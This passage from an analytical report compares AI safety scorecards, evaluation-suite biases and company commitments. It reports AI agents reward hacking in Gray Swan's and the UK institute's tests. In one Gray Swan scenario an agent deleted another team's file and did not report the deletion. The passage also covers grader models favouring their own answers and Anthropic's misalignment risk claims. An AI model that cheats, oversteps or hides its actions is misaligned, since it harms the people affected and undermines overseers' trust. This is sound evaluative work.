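A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for safety frameworks because many of the scores are zero. Two raters will easily agree that a subject is missing but may still disagree about how well a company handles the subjects it discusses.

Neither organisation publishes a figure of this kind. At SaferAI, the second pair of researchers reviewed scores that a colleague had given, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't show whether someone scoring from scratch would have reached the same results. The institute's reviewers grade confidentially, so a C in one domain could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave a B and half a D.

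This makes some of the institute's grades hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have liked the extra detail in the new policy, or the panel's new member may have been more generous, but outsiders can't tell why the grade rose.

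The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025), an indicator sheet, provides some indirect evidence about SaferAI's scores. It has scores for five companies on an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria. According to Stelling and colleagues, only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the assessment, so the scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta should have stayed much the same.

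Seven of the criteria for risk identification appear in both versions, which gives 21 pairs of scores for the three companies. Six pairs match, twelve scores moved by one step on the scale, and three moved by two. Meta's total for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%. By contrast, nearly all of the same companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) match those in the appendix to SaferAI's paper.

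This suggests that scores for risk identification can easily move by a step when the policy has not changed. It is not a proper test of inter-rater agreement, because the sheets don't show who did the scoring, and SaferAI may have tightened its checklists or corrected errors in between. OpenAI's score for covering known risks rose one step, from 50% to 75%. Since that criterion makes up 5% of the total, the change added 1.25 points, which is more than Anthropic's one-point overall lead over OpenAI.

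Publishing every score also exposes inconsistencies. Stelling and colleagues give G42 10% for internal audit in one passage, 25% in another and 50% in the appendix. Changing this score from 10% to 50% raises the governance score by four points, which matches the gap between G42's 38% for governance in the main results and 42% in the appendix. The total changes by only one point, too little to move G42 out of third place. But SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so a sceptical reader would want to check a discrepancy like this.

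The scoring on pausing is also questionable. Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models if its protections are inadequate. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". SaferAI gives both 50%, despite its rule that hedged language should score lower. A reader who thinks 50% is too generous to xAI can change the score and recalculate the total.

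| What an outsider might check | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Quotations from the frameworks | Grading sheets and survey answers |
| Individual scores | All 780 | Average grades for each domain only |
| Reasons | One for every score | Selected comments, without the reviewers' names |
| Weights | Published for every criterion | Equal for the six domains; up to each reviewer within a domain |
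| Agreement between scorers | Not reported | Not reported; individual grades are confidential |

### How weights change the order

A *weight* is the share of a total score that one criterion or group of criteria carries. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions 25%. The table shows how the top five companies would do under two other schemes. "By number of criteria" weights each dimension by how many of the 65 criteria it contains, and "no governance" drops governance and weights the other three dimensions equally.

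| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | By number of criteria | No governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 37 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 23 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance and three on treatment. OpenAI leads on identification and analysis, by six and seven points. So the order depends mostly on how much governance counts. If *w* is the weight of governance and the other dimensions share the rest equally, the totals are:

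Anthropic: 29.3 × (1 − w) + 49 × w

OpenAI: 32.7 × (1 − w) + 35 × w

The two totals are equal when *w* is about 19%. Anthropic leads at higher values of *w*, and OpenAI leads at lower ones. The paper's appendix gives slightly different dimension scores, but they produce almost the same crossover point.

No weight for governance is obviously correct. Someone who thinks that good rules are useless unless somebody can enforce them might give it 40%, while someone who worries that companies set up impressive committees without measuring any danger might give it 15%. Weighting the four categories equally looks neutral, and so does counting every criterion equally. But the second method would make governance 31% of the total, because it has 20 of the 65 criteria, and Anthropic's lead would grow to almost three points. If the four weights were chosen at random, with every combination equally likely,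 Anthropic would finish ahead of OpenAI only about 57% of the time.

G42, which drops to fifth without governance, would already lose third place to Meta if governance counted for less than about 14%.

OpenAI scores higher in all four dimensions than every other company except Anthropic and G42, so it would rank above the other nine whatever weights the dimensions had. The ranking therefore shows fairly clearly that OpenAI's framework has more of what SaferAI looks for than Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's, but it can't settle whether OpenAI's is better than Anthropic's.

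Weights also matter within a dimension. A policy to halt development when protections fail makes up 20% of one part of risk analysis. That part makes up 65% of the dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total score, so the policy counts for 3.25% of the total. Covering the known risks counts for 5%, so a company gains more from listing the dangers well than from promising to stop if it can't control them.

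The institute's reviewers seem to care about pausing much more than SaferAI's weights reflect, judging by how often they mention it. Under those weights, a fall from 50% to zero on this criterion would lower Anthropic's score by only 1.6 points, although that would be enough to put it behind OpenAI.

Anthropic's lead in the institute's index is more secure. Anthropic has or shares the highest grade in every domain. OpenAI has a higher average only in risk assessment, where both companies got a C+. OpenAI would come first only if that domain made up more than half of the total. Readers can't do the same calculation for the indicators within each domain, since nobody outside the panel knows how the reviewers weighted them.

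### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, by 21% to 20%. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. AI Lab Watch covers many safety practices besides frameworks, so its percentages don't measure frameworks alone, and Google DeepMind's 20% on both scales is a coincidence. SaferAI looks only for explicit commitments. Meta's framework has more of these on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

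This explains the gap in AI Lab Watch's scores well. It works less well for the institute's safety frameworks domain, which covers only frameworks and uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. The reviewers may have weighted the dimensions differently than SaferAI did. Google DeepMind leads Meta by seven points on risk treatment and would overtake it in SaferAI's ranking if that dimension counted for more than about 34%. The reviewers also read later documents and credited Meta with publishing more detail on how it identifies risks.

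A change of wording explains part of Google DeepMind's position in SaferAI's ranking. An earlier version of its framework named three councils that could review safety decisions, but the September 2025 version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's score for having an advisory committee fell from 90% in the July 2025 sheet to 10% in SaferAI's paper. This lowered its total by about 0.7 points, which accounts for most of its one-point gap behind Meta.

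Google DeepMind may still have all three councils. SaferAI was right to mark the vaguer document down, because outsiders can no longer hold the company to those arrangements. But a one-point gap doesn't show that Meta manages risk better. The two companies are close in SaferAI's ranking and one grade apart in the institute's, so the disagreement between these two scorecards is small.

### What agreement between scorecards is worth

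SaferAI scored five companies whose frameworks the institute's reviewers also graded. SaferAI ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The reviewers' order is the same except that Google DeepMind comes before Meta.

A *rank correlation* expresses this as a number, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. It uses *d*, the difference between a company's two ranks, and *n*, the number of companies:

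rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one place, so the sum of *d*² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. The correlation is high, but it only weakly supports SaferAI's ranking.

One reason is that there are only five companies. They can be ranked in 120 different orders, five of which would match SaferAI's at least this well, so a random order would have about a 4% chance of doing so. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the companies' reputations could have produced a similar order without anyone reading the frameworks closely. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in SaferAI's scoring. It would have been 0.8 if SaferAI had given governance a little less weight and put OpenAI first.

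The two groups also read different versions of the frameworks. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and the institute's summer reviewers assessed its replacement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) came out before Anthropic replaced that policy, so it is probably a fairer comparison. In that edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI both got a D+. The rank correlation with SaferAI's scores is only about 0.58, partly because the ties limit it to a maximum of 0.87. Still, the two groups agreed less when the documents were probably more alike. One would expect the opposite if both were measuring the same thing accurately.

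The most serious problem is that the two scorecards share sources. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings. The institute's own reviewers did all the grading, so their judgements are at least partly separate. But they may never have seen an important passage that SaferAI overlooked, and no indicator would have prompted them to look for something important that SaferAI's criteria left out. Agreement between the scorecards is therefore some evidence that SaferAI judged its material sensibly, but much weaker evidence that it chose the right material.

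AI Lab Watch also shares evidence with the other two scorecards. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its existential safety domain, adding newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch when they report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded danger thresholds in a draft of the company's framework. This borrowing is sensible because it saves work and lets each group build on what the others know. But a policymaker who treats the three scorecards as independent sources will count some of the evidence twice.

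A group with no access to SaferAI's evidence could test how much the shared material matters by reading the five frameworks and scoring them against its own criteria. If it reached a similar order, that would be much stronger evidence for the ranking than the present agreement of 0.9.

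## Comparing evaluation suites: who wrote, ran and graded the test

Test results depend on people's choices, even though they look more objective than a scorecard. Nobody has to decide whether a policy deserves 25% or 50%, because a computer puts the same questions to every model and counts the right answers. But somebody chooses the questions, sets up the models, decides how to mark the answers and picks the results to publish. Developers often make all four choices themselves, and any one of them can change the models' ranking even if every published statement is true.

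### Four choices behind a score

Suppose a developer compares its model, A, with a rival's model, B. A solves 80% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks, while B solves 70% and 75%.

- *Test items.* On a suite of 150 coding tasks and 50 writing tasks, A wins by 75% to 71%. With the numbers reversed, B wins by 74% to 65%.
- *Model version and settings.* A model that solves a hard task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The developer could give A five attempts and copy B's single-attempt score from the rival's website.
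- *Grader.* If the two models write equally good essays, but the grader marks A's four points too high, A wins by four points.
- *Published results.* If two equally good models take eight tests, A will win about four of them by luck, and the developer can report those four.

A careful reader can spot the first three in a detailed report, but usually not the fourth, because only someone with inside access, such as an auditor, can count the tests that a company ran but did not report.

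### Who wrote the questions

Hand-written tests become too easy for new models within months, so some developers now have language models write the questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a model takes a test that it also writes and marks. Four of the five authors work at Google, which makes Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models in the study.

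Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best and models can tie.

| Model | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
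| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked first on its own test. Claude also ranked last on both of the others, so its self-ranking was 0.55 places better than its average ranking from the other models.

To see how much of this advantage came from writing the questions, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with an independent metric instead. Claude's advantage on its own test fell from 0.55 places to 0.09, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24. An outside grader would therefore have removed most of the advantage for Claude but very little of it for GPT-4.1. The remaining advantage probably arises because each model writes in its own habitual patterns and then translates those patterns better than its rivals do. Gemini was the extreme case, with heavy repetition in 22% of its texts.

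The researchers chose languages in which the models are fairly weak, because all three models score almost perfectly in their stronger languages. The effect could be much smaller in an English safety test. But the general problem also arises when people write the questions, because a developer that writes its own safety suite will naturally think of the dangers it has already trained its model to handle.

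### Which version ran, and with what settings

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 did very well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes the operator, LMArena, as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. The votes were real and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, but people who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank still got a different model.

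Settings can matter as much as versions. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside testers on behalf of government evaluators from nine countries and the EU. It lists settings that can change a score, including how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, because some hosts run a compressed version.

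The network advises testers to use the same marking criteria and graders for every model, but not always the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. This is reasonable, but it could let an interested tester favour one model. A developer might spend a week adjusting prompts for its own model and an afternoon on prompts for a rival's. The network also advises testers to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This stops them from tuning prompts to the reported questions, but it does not equalise the effort, so a reader should check how much tuning each model received.

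The obvious way to check a developer's score is for an outsider to rerun the test. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different setup or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had first tested. Both scores could be accurate, but the second would have been more useful to a customer choosing a model because it measured the released version.

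Reruns will also differ by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rerun on 100 similar questions could easily give 78% even if nobody did anything wrong. For the same reason, a rival model's score of 87% would not show that it was better.

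A rerun may be less independent than it looks. The network tells testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores and to investigate large gaps. This helps catch faulty setups, but testers who look for faults only when they disagree with the developer will tend to end up agreeing. It would help if testers published their first results and listed what they changed.

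### Graders that favour their own answers

When answers are too open-ended for a program to check, testers often have a language model grade them. *Self-preference* is when such a grader gives its own answers higher marks than equally good answers from other models. It is hard to measure because a grader that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones, and high marks for its own answers may only reflect lenient grading of every model.

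One solution is to bring in an outside judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

grader's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the grader's own)

β measures how closely the grader follows the human ratings, and γ measures its self-preference. With leniency at zero, β at 0.8 and γ at 0.25, the grader gives its own answer 0.65 and the other answer 0.40 when people rate both at 0.5. The full version has a similar term for answers by models from the same company.

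Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven models answer questions about pictures and then grade every model's answers. They calculated a *residual*, the difference between the mark a model gives itself and the mark expected from its ability and its leniency as a grader. Suppose the average mark is 55, and one model usually gets five points more than average and usually gives three points more than other graders. Its expected mark for itself is 63, so if it gives itself 66, the residual is three points.

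A third method uses questions with answers that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often graders wrongly marked them as met. They divided each grader's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

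The results vary enormously.

| Study and task | Compared with | Strongest self-preference | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues, questions and summaries | Human ratings | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 0.02 where most scores were between 0.90 and 1 | Two older Claude models; Llama 3 8B marked itself down |
| Teja and colleagues, pictures | All eleven graders | 12.9 points for the smallest model; 2.6 on average | None; every model favoured itself |
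| Pombal and colleagues, code | Programs that run the code | GPT-5, a ratio of 20 | Gemma 3 27B, 1.03; Qwen 3 235B, 0.83 |
| Pombal and colleagues, medical advice | Majority vote of five graders | Gemma 3 4B, 10.9 points out of 100; GPT-5, 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick, −0.2 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OPOR-Bench*, crisis reports | Marks for other models | DeepSeek-V3, 0.03 on a five-point scale | GPT-4o, −0.02 |

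GPT-5's ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. It did so at most 5% of the time, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the harder groups, which is still a large bias. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 on the hardest answers, where the data no longer clearly show any bias.

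Yu and colleagues report very small self-preference effects, but they seem to compare a grader's marks for its own reports with its marks for other models' reports, which may differ in quality. Their published scores allow a better comparison. DeepSeek-V3's reports outscore GPT-4o's by 0.06 points when DeepSeek-V3 is the grader and by 0.02 when GPT-4o is, so self-preference does look negligible there. DeepSeek-V3 may still be a poor grader, because it gave all the reports marks about 0.4 points higher than GPT-4o did, and on several criteria its marks hardly matched those of human experts.

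Small biases matter when models have similar scores. The bias of 0.02 in the first row of the table is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-grading can also hide real differences, since in the picture study it helped the smallest model most. The best-supported remedy is a panel of graders from different companies. On an instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders.

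Replacing the language model with fixed rules may cause other errors. In October 2026, the operator of Chatbot Arena switched from fixed rules to a language model for one of its scores for AI agents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rules had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. Both methods can be defended, but changing the grader may move an agent up or down even when the agent hasn't changed.

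### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer that can test many versions in private and publish only the best one has an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck, and the highest of several scores has probably had more than its share. In symbols, for two or more versions whose measured scores vary by chance:

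expected value of the highest score > expected value of a single score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers were testing private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

They also tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The first score was uncertain by about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 16 points too high. A developer gains more by entering versions that really differ, because it can also choose the one that voters like most. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

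The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they describe its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would win less than 52% of votes against an equal model. It expects this gain to disappear as new users vote. It adds that the two identical copies scored within the margin of error, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity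 allowed.

LMArena is right that the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and that fresh votes will remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. Its point about the margin of error is weaker, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is taking advantage of that margin. Fresh votes also don't remove the rest of the gain, which comes from choosing the version that voters prefer. LMArena considers this a real improvement and a service to users. That answer is fair if readers want to know which model people like talking to, but much less convincing if they read the ranking as a measure of accuracy or safety.

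The two sides also disagree about access to voters' questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the leaderboard and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an automated grader, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, along with the private versions they entered for the study. LMArena depends on developers to supply models. The main disagreement is about numbers that LMArena could publish, so a reader doesn't need to settle whose interest is stronger.

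The operator, now called Arena, has accepted part of the criticism. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as updated in April 2026, labels a model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive if its developer tested it anonymously before release. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Without these changes, readers can't tell whether a score comes from a developer's first attempt or its thirtieth. Drug trials had the same problem before journals required companies to register them.

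### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for these tests so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

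Under this arrangement, the company whose model was being tested made none of the four choices. Some findings also went against the tester's interest. Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models in most of its tests. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed their tests while working on their own models, so each knew its own models' weaknesses better than its rival's. The scoring could also favour one side. In OpenAI's test for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which looks like caution if the score counts wrong answers and like failure if it counts useful ones.

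As rivals, the two companies had little reason to look for weaknesses they shared. All the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay a launch. The companies were also on good enough terms to cooperate, and a company with more to hide might refuse. A third-party evaluator with the access and time that AEF-1 requires could avoid some of these problems, but it would probably still need the developers' permission.

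### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. One of the 17 tests measures *reward hacking*, finding a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly.

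*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which each AI agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

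The final figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is less than 4 percentage points, so replacing a single scenario could reverse their order. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is equivalent to more than 14 scenarios. A company choosing an agent can rely much more on the gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash than on the gap between the other two.

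Gray Swan's approach solves several of the problems above. One outside organisation runs every model, so no developer picks its own settings or withholds a bad score. Gray Swan keeps the questions private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from rerunning the scenarios or checking whether they are fair. Only 20 of the 78 models on the tracker have a result for cheating, so a reader should also check which models are missing.

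The definition of cheating is another choice, and it covers both tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary, as the agent did when it deleted the file. Some people would call the deletion careless rather than dishonest. A separate rate for each kind of cheating would let readers decide which kinds matter to them.

Alarming results could bring Gray Swan customers who are worried about AI agents, but good results for a developer may make that developer more likely to become a client. Readers would need to know which of the ranked developers pay Gray Swan. Neither incentive easily explains the large gaps between models, especially since Google has models in both the upper and lower parts of the ranking.

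The press has already gone further than the results. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asked whether this was the end of reward hacking, although two models in the same test cheated in more than half of their runs. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder, in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, reports that the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the same companies that lead Gray Swan's ranking. The findings don't contradict each other, because the institute tested older models on hacking tasks. But a low rate of cheating on ordinary office work may not hold on harder tasks. Cheating can also inflate a capability score, since a model that finds the answer in a stray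 file seems to have solved the problem.

### The minimum for comparing two suites

ISED proposes that every evaluator report at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The network's guidance adds detail on settings and graders. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2026) dates that guidance to July 2026 and notes that it does not cover how to interpret results. The guidance also leaves out tests of AI agents and of how models tend to behave, so it is only a starting point for a test like Gray Swan's.

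Taken together, the two documents suggest that a reader needs the following for each suite:

| What to find out | Why it could change the ranking |
|---|---|
| What the test should measure, and for what kind of use | Two "biology" tests may measure textbook knowledge and laboratory skill |
| Who wrote the questions, how many there are, and whether developers could have trained on them | A model may have an advantage on familiar questions |
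| The version, host, settings and number of attempts for every model | One model may have had more attempts or better prompts |
| Who or what marked the answers, and how well the marks matched human judgement | Graders differ in leniency and may favour their own company's models |
| The confidence interval for each score | A lead of a few points may be luck |
| Which tests and models the evaluator planned, and which it left out | The published results may be the best of many |
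| Who paid, and what ties the evaluator has to the developers | The reader will know which of the other answers to check first |

The sixth item is the hardest to get. ISED's minimum does not include a list of unpublished results, but the network describes *preregistration* as best practice, meaning that testers write down and approve their plans before they start. If an evaluator has published such a plan, a reader can compare it with the final report and see what is missing.

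If either suite lacks details of its settings or grader, it is safer not to compare scores across the two. A model that scores 80% on one suite may be no better than a model that scores 70% on the other. The reader can still check whether models tested on both suites rank in the same order and, if they do, look at who wrote and graded each suite before treating the agreement as confirmation.

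## Checking published policies against conduct and inside evidence

Scorecards rate what companies write, and evaluation suites measure how models behave in a test, so neither can establish whether a company does what its policy promises. Some evidence of this is public, such as a missing document or a rewritten pledge. The rest is inside the companies, and outsiders learn of it only if a company lets someone examine it and report what they find.

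### Errors in both directions

Someone who judges by documents alone can underrate a company that does more than it publishes. xAI, for example, may have guarded its models well even though SaferAI gave it a zero for security measures. This error could become more common because California now requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish. A cautious lawyer will advise them to promise only what they are sure to deliver, so a framework can become vaguer while the company's practice stays the same.

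The opposite error is to overrate a company that doesn't keep its promises. Anthropic leads both main scorecards, but in August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the disclosure. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the policy, since Anthropic's own staff did not know about it.

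### Broken, rewritten and kept commitments

Failure to publish a promised document is the easiest breach to prove. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the promised model card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and known limits. It published one about six weeks later. Some of the loudest complaints came from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had neglected the testing or had only failed to report it.

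Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The table compares two companies' policy commitments before and after a revision.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: pause training a model that needs stronger security until that security is in place and proves sufficient | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic judges both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
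| OpenAI | December 2023: develop a model further only if its risk, after protections, is "high" or lower | April 2025: halt at "critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, with an option to relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |

Both revisions made the company's restraint depend partly on its rivals. The argument for this, which could well be true, is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. But a pledge that weakens when a rival moves ahead gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new conditions are harder to check, too. An auditor could establish whether Anthropic had met a particular security standard, but whether Anthropic leads the race is a matter of opinion, and the new text leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

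Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange about this change between the critic Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected to a second, weaker framework, which he said has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards. These measures are a better answer than the appeal to flexibility, because a company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to pay for them. But they don't replace the pledge, since Anthropic is free to stop funding them.

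Companies sometimes take safety measures that they no longer promise to take. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. A scorecard that rated only their pause commitments would have missed this. However, the reports came from the companies themselves, and slowing one kind of training need not slow the company as a whole. In November, ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* on an outside assessment that found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

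The most systematic check of conduct against promises covers an older set of voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered eight subjects, including testing by outside experts, labels for AI-generated content and the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

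Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves, so those zeros don't show that companies broke their promises. The researchers' conclusion is more modest and hard to dispute: companies that make public commitments should also disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet them. Where disclosure would be dangerous, as it can be for security, someone has to check inside the company.

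### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's unpublished evidence several times in 2026. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The 186-page August edition covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

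The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument as a series of claims:

- The models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
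- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do much harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it, though they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have built a misaligned model on purpose. Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, which is not really an outside check.

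METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

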